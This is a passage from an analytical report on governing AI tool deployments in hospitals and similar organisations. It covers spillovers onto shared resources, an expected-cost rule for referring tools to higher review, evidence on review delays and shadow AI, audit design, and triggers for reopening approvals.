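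Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test. Chen and colleagues found no difference in care between the two groups of patients without access. But patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 11,666 study visits to exposed doctors, or about 9%. The share of all visits to these doctors was even lower, because the experiment excluded walk-in patients, who made about a third of all outpatient visits. Doctors might adapt more if half their patients arrived with AI advice.

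The design also covers only one kind of spillover. About 157 more visits involved tests over the month, or five a day. If both groups of doctors used the same laboratory, a longer queue there would delay all their patients equally, and comparing the groups would not reveal the delay. The hospital has about 900 outpatient visits a day. If the chatbot had the same effect on all of them, 24 more visits a day would involve tests, and laboratory staff might notice the difference.

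New York City's public schools tried to prevent displacement before starting a trial. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with the school system to recommend good nearby high school programmes to students likely to get in. In simulations, recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student sharply reduced the chance of admission, even for students whose predicted chance had been at least 99%. Students with few good programmes nearby lost most. The researchers therefore limited how many students received a recommendation for each programme.

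In the trial, 5.6% of the 444 students who received recommendations got a place at a recommended programme. Among the 822 students who received none, 3.3% got a place at a programme the system would have recommended. Chance could plausibly explain this difference. No student was rejected by a programme that the system had recommended to them, which suggests that the limit worked at this scale. The trial is much weaker evidence about effects on other applicants. The difference is about ten places, and more than half of the recommended programmes had more applicants than seats the year before, so some of those places might otherwise have gone to other students.

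*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss trial that compared AI recommendations on where refugees should live with recommendations that imitated the existing system. Each group of refugees had its own identical set of places in each canton, so a refugee in one group could not take a place from someone in the other. This made the comparison fairer, but refugees could still compete for work with each other and with local people after they arrived.

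Other recent studies acknowledge spillovers without measuring them. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) deliberately leaves competition among job seekers out of its model for designing job recommendations. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which studies a cover-letter tool, explains that its estimate combines the benefit to each user with any difference between the tool's market-wide effects on users and on non-users.

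### What a small unit can do without a trial

A department can start by measuring the total for the resource it shares. In the two-clinic example, whoever runs the waiting list could see that the clinics filled 100 appointments a week both before and after A adopted the tool. A's manager could tell from that total alone that the gain of 10 had not helped patients overall. The department should collect the total for several weeks before the pilot, since one week's figure may be unusual.

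The unit can also simulate the tool's effects on old data before anyone uses it. Chiang and colleagues used the previous year's applications to simulate what would happen if many students followed the same advice. The emergency department could run the bed model on last winter's requests and calculate how much later each surgical patient would have got a bed. A simulation can't predict how staff will react to the ranking, but it doesn't delay any patients.

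If the pilot compares users with non-users, the department can leave out the non-users who are most exposed to the tool and see whether the result changes. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) did this by excluding researchers connected to colleagues who used AI. The estimated productivity gain remained large, so contamination of the comparison group could not explain it. The paper adds that this check does not put an upper limit on the size of a spillover.

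### When a short pilot finds nothing

A pilot may be too small to detect a delay for surgical patients. Suppose their waits have a standard deviation of two hours, and the hospital compares 240 patients before the pilot with 240 during it. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 21 minutes either way, so the hospital would probably miss a real delay of 15 minutes. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,000 patients in each period, or 17 weeks each at 60 patients a week. The hospital would need even more than that, because one busy week delays many patients together. A pilot report should therefore state the longest delay the data cannot rule out, instead of just reporting "no effect".

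Harm is harder to detect when it is spread across more clinics. If 20 clinics shared the loss of clinic B's ten appointments, each would lose one every two weeks. None of them could distinguish that from ordinary variation, although patients would lose just as many appointments in total.

A pilot may also miss effects outside the unit because it runs when there is capacity to spare. In the French experiment, displacement was concentrated in weak labour markets, where people were competing for fewer jobs. A hospital that tests the bed model in June, when most wards have empty beds, will learn little about the model's effects in January, when beds are scarce.

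Some effects take longer to appear than most pilots last. In the Swiss trial, employment in the two groups was almost the same throughout the first year. After three years, families and individuals placed using AI recommendations were 5.2 percentage points more likely to include an adult with a job. Bansak and colleagues would have missed this intended effect if they had stopped after 12 months.

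## Where should the line for higher review be drawn, and what should reopen an approval?

A department usually has to decide whether to refer a deployment before anyone has measured its spillovers. Higher review is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the staff time it takes and the delay to useful tools.

### A rule for referral

Let *p* be the chance that a deployment has a spillover, *L* the loss the spillover would cause others, *r* the share of that loss that review would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review, including delay. Every review costs the hospital *c*, but it prevents a loss of *L* × *r* only when there would have been a spillover, so the average loss prevented is *p* × *L* × *r*. The department should refer the deployment for higher review when *p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

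Suppose a clinic's scheduling tool might overload the laboratory, costing other departments $10,000 a week for 50 weeks before anyone traced the cause. The loss, *L*, is then $500,000. If review would prevent 60% of this loss, it would save $300,000 when there is a spillover, which has probability *p*. The review takes $4,000 of staff time, and an eight-week wait postpones benefits of $2,000 a week, so the cost of review, *c*, is $20,000. The clinic should refer the tool for higher review if *p* is above 20,000/300,000, or about 6.7%.

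A slower committee should review fewer tools. If the wait were six months, as it was for FinCo's low-risk prototype, *c* would be $56,000 and the line would rise to almost 19%.

The share *r* is the hardest number to estimate. In 2023 GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported that there were no validated measures of how effective research ethics boards are, although the US has had them since the 1970s. If review prevented only 20% of the loss, the line would be at 20%.

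The hospital can do this calculation once to choose its trigger rules, so departments don't need to repeat it for every proposal. If one in five tools that draw on a full shared resource has delayed other people, drawing on such a resource should trigger referral. Writing to the shared calendar should not trigger referral if only one in 50 tools that do so has caused trouble.

### Uncertainty and irreversible harm

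When *p* is uncertain, the approver can use its average. If *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the average is 10.5%, which is above the line. But it may be better to find out first which value is right. Referring the tool regardless saves an average of $11,500 net, while referring it only if *p* is 20% saves an average of $20,000 net. Finding out is therefore worth up to $8,500, and a phone call to the laboratory costs much less.

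Uncertainty about *L* can change the decision because a few losses may be very large. With *p* at 5% and *L* at its most likely value of $200,000, review would save $6,000 on average. If there is a one in ten chance that *L* is $5 million instead, the average loss is $680,000 and the expected saving is $20,400, just enough to justify referral.

The chance and the size of a spillover can also rise together, since both depend on how full a shared resource is. Suppose the laboratory is equally likely to be quiet (*p* = 1%, *L* = $100,000) or busy (*p* = 9%, *L* = $900,000). Using the averages, 5% and $500,000, gives an expected saving of $15,000. Calculating the saving for each case and then averaging gives $24,600, which is above the cost of review.

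The line for higher review should be higher when the harm can be reversed. If the laboratory would notice the extra patients and the clinic would switch the tool off within five weeks, *L* falls to $50,000, and referral is worthwhile only if *p* is above 67%. Early detection helps much less if nobody can undo the harm.

The rule also compares averages, which works when a hospital approves many tools with modest risks, but not when a loss could never be repaired. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million disclosure of patient records gives an expected saving of only $6,000, but the hospital may still reasonably refuse to let one department take that risk for everyone. It can keep a short list of irreversible effects that always require higher review, and let a department avoid that review by removing the permissions that make those effects possible.

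### What an imperfect screen lets through

Suppose departments propose 200 tools a year, of which 20 have spillovers. Suppose also that the screening form flags 80% of those 20 and clears 85% of the other 180.

| | Referred | Cleared for local approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real spillover** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **No real spillover** | 27 | 153 | 180 |
| **Total** | 43 | 157 | 200 |

The form misses four spillovers and refers 27 tools needlessly. It is still useful because the 6.7% line falls between the share of referred tools that have spillovers (37%) and the share of cleared tools that do (2.5%). The next table applies the costs from the laboratory example and adds a stricter form that catches 95% of spillovers but clears only 60% of tools without them.

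| Policy | Cost of reviews | Remaining loss to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refer nothing** | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Refer everything** | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| **Use the form** | $0.86 million | $5.2 million | $6.06 million |
| **Use the stricter form** | $1.82 million | $4.3 million | $6.12 million |

Each spillover the committee catches saves $300,000, enough to pay for 15 reviews. The stricter form catches three more spillovers but requires 48 more reviews, or 16 per spillover, so it is slightly worse. It would be much worse if the extra cases created a queue and raised the cost of every review.

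With the original form, $3.2 million of the remaining loss comes from spillovers that the committee examined but did not fully prevent. Improving reviews enough to raise *r* from 0.6 to 0.8 would save $1.6 million, about as much as a form that made no mistakes would save.

### What central review costs

Research ethics provides some of the best measurements of delay, because many boards have reviewed the same study. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked a brain injury study through approval at hospitals across Europe. The median time to approval was 138 days for centres that needed central approval and 50 days for those that needed only local approval.

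Only ten centres with local approval had figures, and differences between countries may explain part of the gap. Duplicate reviews may explain more of it. The median was 98 days where one central approval covered the whole country, and 189 days where other centres also had to carry out their own extensive reviews.

Central review can also save time if it replaces several local reviews. IFP, a think tank that wants researchers to have more choice of ethics board, cites a US trial of flu vaccines in which hospitals that used a central board got approval in 81 days instead of 121. These hospitals reported higher costs at first, and some repeated parts of the review anyway. *Lessons learned from the conduct of inpatient clinical trials in a pandemic* also describes some sites repeating reviews after regulations made central review mandatory. A hospital that moves security testing to a central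 team should stop asking departments to do it too.

Much of the delay can come before a committee sees anything. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) tracked one study through 14 boards. Local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit it, and the boards took 14 days to approve it, so a hospital that counted only the committee's time would miss about three-quarters of the wait. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions contributed to the delay in submitting.

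DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed releases, with no evidence that fewer changes failed. Teams that wait for approval tend to release larger batches of changes, which are riskier. But teams can mostly see failed software changes for themselves, so these findings are weaker evidence about spillovers.

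Overload can lower *r* as well as raise *c*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that as AI increased the volume of code at one company, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. AI committees may face similar growth in volume. *The VIBE-HI framework* notes that in March 2026 Epic announced a platform that lets anyone on a health system's staff set up AI agents without writing code.

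If proposals keep growing at a compound rate, adding reviewers only delays overload, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows for patent offices, courts and journals. At 30% growth a year, doubling a committee's capacity delays overload by about 2.6 years, whatever the committee's size. The new posts may also stay empty. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

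Abandoned projects are hard to count, because a team that gives up may leave no record. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that innovation at FinCo had "ground to a halt" a year after it set up its committees, but they don't say how many projects its teams dropped. They recommend tracking how long decisions take, as well as incidents, which would at least show when a queue is growing.

Unapproved use is better documented. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. All but one organisation reported unapproved AI use, and the exception had blocked such tools early. The causes included slow planning and approval, but also convenience, cost and weak internal systems. Some staff kept using their own tools after their employer provided an approved one, so faster review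 would probably reduce unapproved use without ending it. The interviewees knew of unapproved chatbots and similar tools, but no unapproved agents.

Hospital doctors give similar reasons. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026), Petersson, Irgang and colleagues analysed answers from 357 physicians, some of whom used tools such as ChatGPT to make up for gaps in their hospitals' systems. The survey covered only physicians who already used AI, so it can't show how common this is.

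The percentages in industry surveys rely on executives' impressions. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which 47% of 202 senior AI executives said their organisation had bypassed its own process for an urgent deployment. A rule that many teams bypass has a lower *r* than it appears to.

### What a central body may not know

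Central reviewers can miss effects because they don't know how people work in each place. According to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, sometimes central ethics boards don't ask for local information or hospitals don't supply it. A board may then approve research that breaks a state's law, or assume a treatment is standard everywhere when some hospitals don't use it.

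In *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, members of local boards make a broader case for local review, saying that they know their patients and the researchers' track records. All of them preferred local review, but they were defending their own role. IFP argues instead that a board inside an institution may give in to its powerful or well-funded researchers, while an outside board is more independent and sees more studies of each kind.

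Both arguments apply to the bed model. The surgical ward knows that surgical patients wait longest on Monday evenings, but the central committee and the emergency department may not. Local knowledge is therefore a reason to consult the units that would be affected, and only sometimes a reason to leave the decision with the unit that wants the tool.

The committee also has to ask for specific facts. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* notes that US rules require sites to send central boards "local context" but don't properly define the term. A question such as "How many patients were waiting at your busiest hour last week?" is more likely to get a useful answer than "Are there any local considerations?"

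### Between local and central approval

A hospital can involve the people affected without sending every tool to a committee.

| Arrangement | When it is enough | When it is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice to affected units** | The effect is small and reversible, and the units can recognise it and object | The owning unit gains too much to heed an objection |
| **Consent of affected units** | A few known units bear the cost and can speak for everyone affected | Many people each lose a little, or the units cannot agree |
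| **Approval by class** | Similar tools have a record of negligible spillovers | A tool exceeds the written limits, or the total effect is growing |
| **Capped trial** | The spillover is uncertain and reversible, and someone measures it outside the unit | The harm is permanent or appears only after the trial |
| **Higher review** | Many groups gain or lose, units disagree, or the tool could bind the whole organisation | The committee has no responsibility for some of those affected |

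*Notice* works best with a deadline. The clinic could tell the laboratory about its scheduling tool and start using it after ten working days unless the laboratory objected. An objection would send the tool to higher review. Similarly, DORA still sees a role for change boards in notifying teams and coordinating their work, even where the boards no longer approve each change.

*Consent* suits the heart-tracing tool because cardiology can say how many extra referrals it can accept. But a refusal shouldn't be final, or one department could block a tool that helps everyone else much more than it harms that department. The committee can settle such disputes, perhaps by moving money or staff to the department that would be worse off.

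A manager also can't consent on behalf of patients or the public. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026) describes a data platform that NHS England credits with a 15% reduction in discharge delays. About 60,000 patients withdrew their records over roughly four months in 2026. A minister linked the withdrawals to press coverage of the supplier, Palantir.

*Approval by class* resembles a categorical exclusion in environmental law and would suit meeting summarisers like the one in physiotherapy. For tools that use a shared resource, the written limits should include a cap on their combined use. Cardiology can absorb the extra referrals from five clinics, so a class approval for the heart-tracing tool could cover the first five clinics, but a sixth would need a separate decision.

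A *capped trial* reduces *L*. If the scheduling tool could cost others $10,000 a week and the trial is limited to six weeks, *L* is at most $60,000, and referral is worthwhile only if *p* is above 56%. The cap should also cover the number of patients, in case the weekly loss is larger than expected. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of governance in that field, recommends gradual deployment with a clear scope and, for high-risk uses, a rollback plan written in advance. The hospital should also limit renewals, because eight renewals of a six-week trial would let a clinic use the tool for a year without review.

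### Checking the unit's own rating

Proposers make mistakes when they rate their own projects, so someone else should check at least some of the ratings. A separate screener can check every form before deployment. At one hour and $100 per form, 200 checks would cost $20,000 a year, the same as a single full review. Catching one of the four missed spillovers would save $280,000 after paying for that project's review.

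The screener shouldn't rely on the form alone, and should call whoever runs any shared resource the tool uses. Screeners also disagree with each other. Of the 14 boards Patel and colleagues followed, 12 used a faster procedure for the study and two discussed it at a full meeting.

*Random audits* check a sample of the cleared tools, usually after people have started using them. They take less work than checking every tool but catch few individual mistakes. If the hospital audited 16 of the 157 cleared tools, it would have a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four missed spillovers.

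Audits are more useful for testing the form itself. If 44 randomly chosen cleared tools had no spillovers, the hospital could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6.7% of all cleared tools had one, few enough to justify local approval for the group as a whole. At 16 audits a year, reaching 44 would take almost three years, so a hospital with a new form should audit more at the start.

Audits can also discourage departments from deliberately understating effects, but only if the penalty is serious. If a false answer spares a department an eight-week wait, a 10% chance of an audit deters it only if the penalty is worse than an 80-week wait. Losing the right to local approval for two years might be enough. No penalty will prevent a false answer from a department that doesn't know about the effect.

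*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) uses a similar design for an AI system that decides insurance appeals. Clear cases go into a queue, where people check 10% of them, and difficult cases wait for a person's approval. Five of the 11 test cases went into the queue. That shows how much work the design might save, but five cases are far too few to show that checking only 10% is safe.

A hospital could have a separate screener check every form that mentions a shared resource or another unit's system, or has an answer marked unknown, and audit a random sample of the rest. The online questionnaire for research ethics is one model for this. Researchers completed it in less than 15 minutes on average, and the Association for Psychological Science notes that its records let ethics boards monitor self-reviewed studies without reviewing each one.

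### What should reopen an approval

An approval covers a tool as the unit described it at the time. Canada requires departments to update their assessments before a system goes into production, but many changes happen later. The approval should list the changes that would reopen it and specify whether the unit can keep using the tool during the new review.

| Change | Example of a written trigger | Use in the meantime |
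|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Another team or profession wants to use the tool | Existing users continue |
| **Tools or authority** | The tool would gain write access or act without a person's approval | The change waits |
| **Data** | The tool would use a new category of data or keep data longer | The change waits |
| **Volume** | Weekly output reaches twice the approved level | Use continues at that level |
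| **Vendor's model** | The vendor replaces the model or adds an AI feature | The old version continues, or the unit tests the new one before relying on it |
| **Adoption by other units** | Total use would exceed the spare capacity of a shared resource | Existing units continue |
| **Outside complaint** | Someone outside the unit reports a plausible harm | A person outside the unit decides whether to pause the tool |
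| **Expiry** | The approval reaches its end date | Use stops unless someone renews the approval |

When a change reopens an approval, the unit can repeat the screening and refer the tool for full review only if the change raises *p* × *L* × *r* above *c*. For example, if the form-filling assistant grew from 60 users to 600, *L* would be ten times as large even though the software was the same.

*ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for psychotherapy that combines AI with virtual reality, uses several triggers for renewed review. Where an existing committee oversees the therapy, it conducts a formal review twice a year and a check before each major update. Its checklist includes data changes and the incident log. A practitioner working under the lightest version of the protocol must refer the case to a committee if any single risk score rises by at least one point or if the total passes eight, which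 can happen through several smaller increases.

Units may not notice some of these changes. Staff told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that vendors were switching on AI features without a formal assessment, and that employees were using approved software and data in ways nobody had assessed. The contract should require vendors to give notice of a new model or feature. The unit should also keep test cases from before the update, including some whose results other departments use, and rerun them afterwards.

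The hospital needs a central inventory to notice when other units adopt the same tool, and many hospitals may lack one. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies on AI inventories and on tracing where their systems came from.

People need a way to complain about a deployment without going through the unit that owns it. One plausible complaint should be enough to trigger a short check, because people who each lose only a few minutes rarely complain.

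An expiry date covers changes that nobody notices or reports. The best interval between checks depends on the cost of a check (*k*), the chance per year that a tool develops an unnoticed spillover (*q*), and the yearly cost of that spillover (*D*). Checking every *T* years costs *k*/*T* a year. A spillover that starts at a random time lasts *T*/2 years on average before the next check, so the expected loss is *qDT*/2 a year. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives *T* = √(2*k*/(*qD*)).

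If a check costs $2,000 and there is a 5% chance per year of a spillover that would cost $10,000 a week, the approval should expire after about five months. If the spillover would cost only $1,000 a week, the approval can last 15 months. Physiotherapy's meeting summariser has almost no way to affect anyone else while it stays within its limits, so the hospital could set a much later expiry date and rely mainly on the other triggers.
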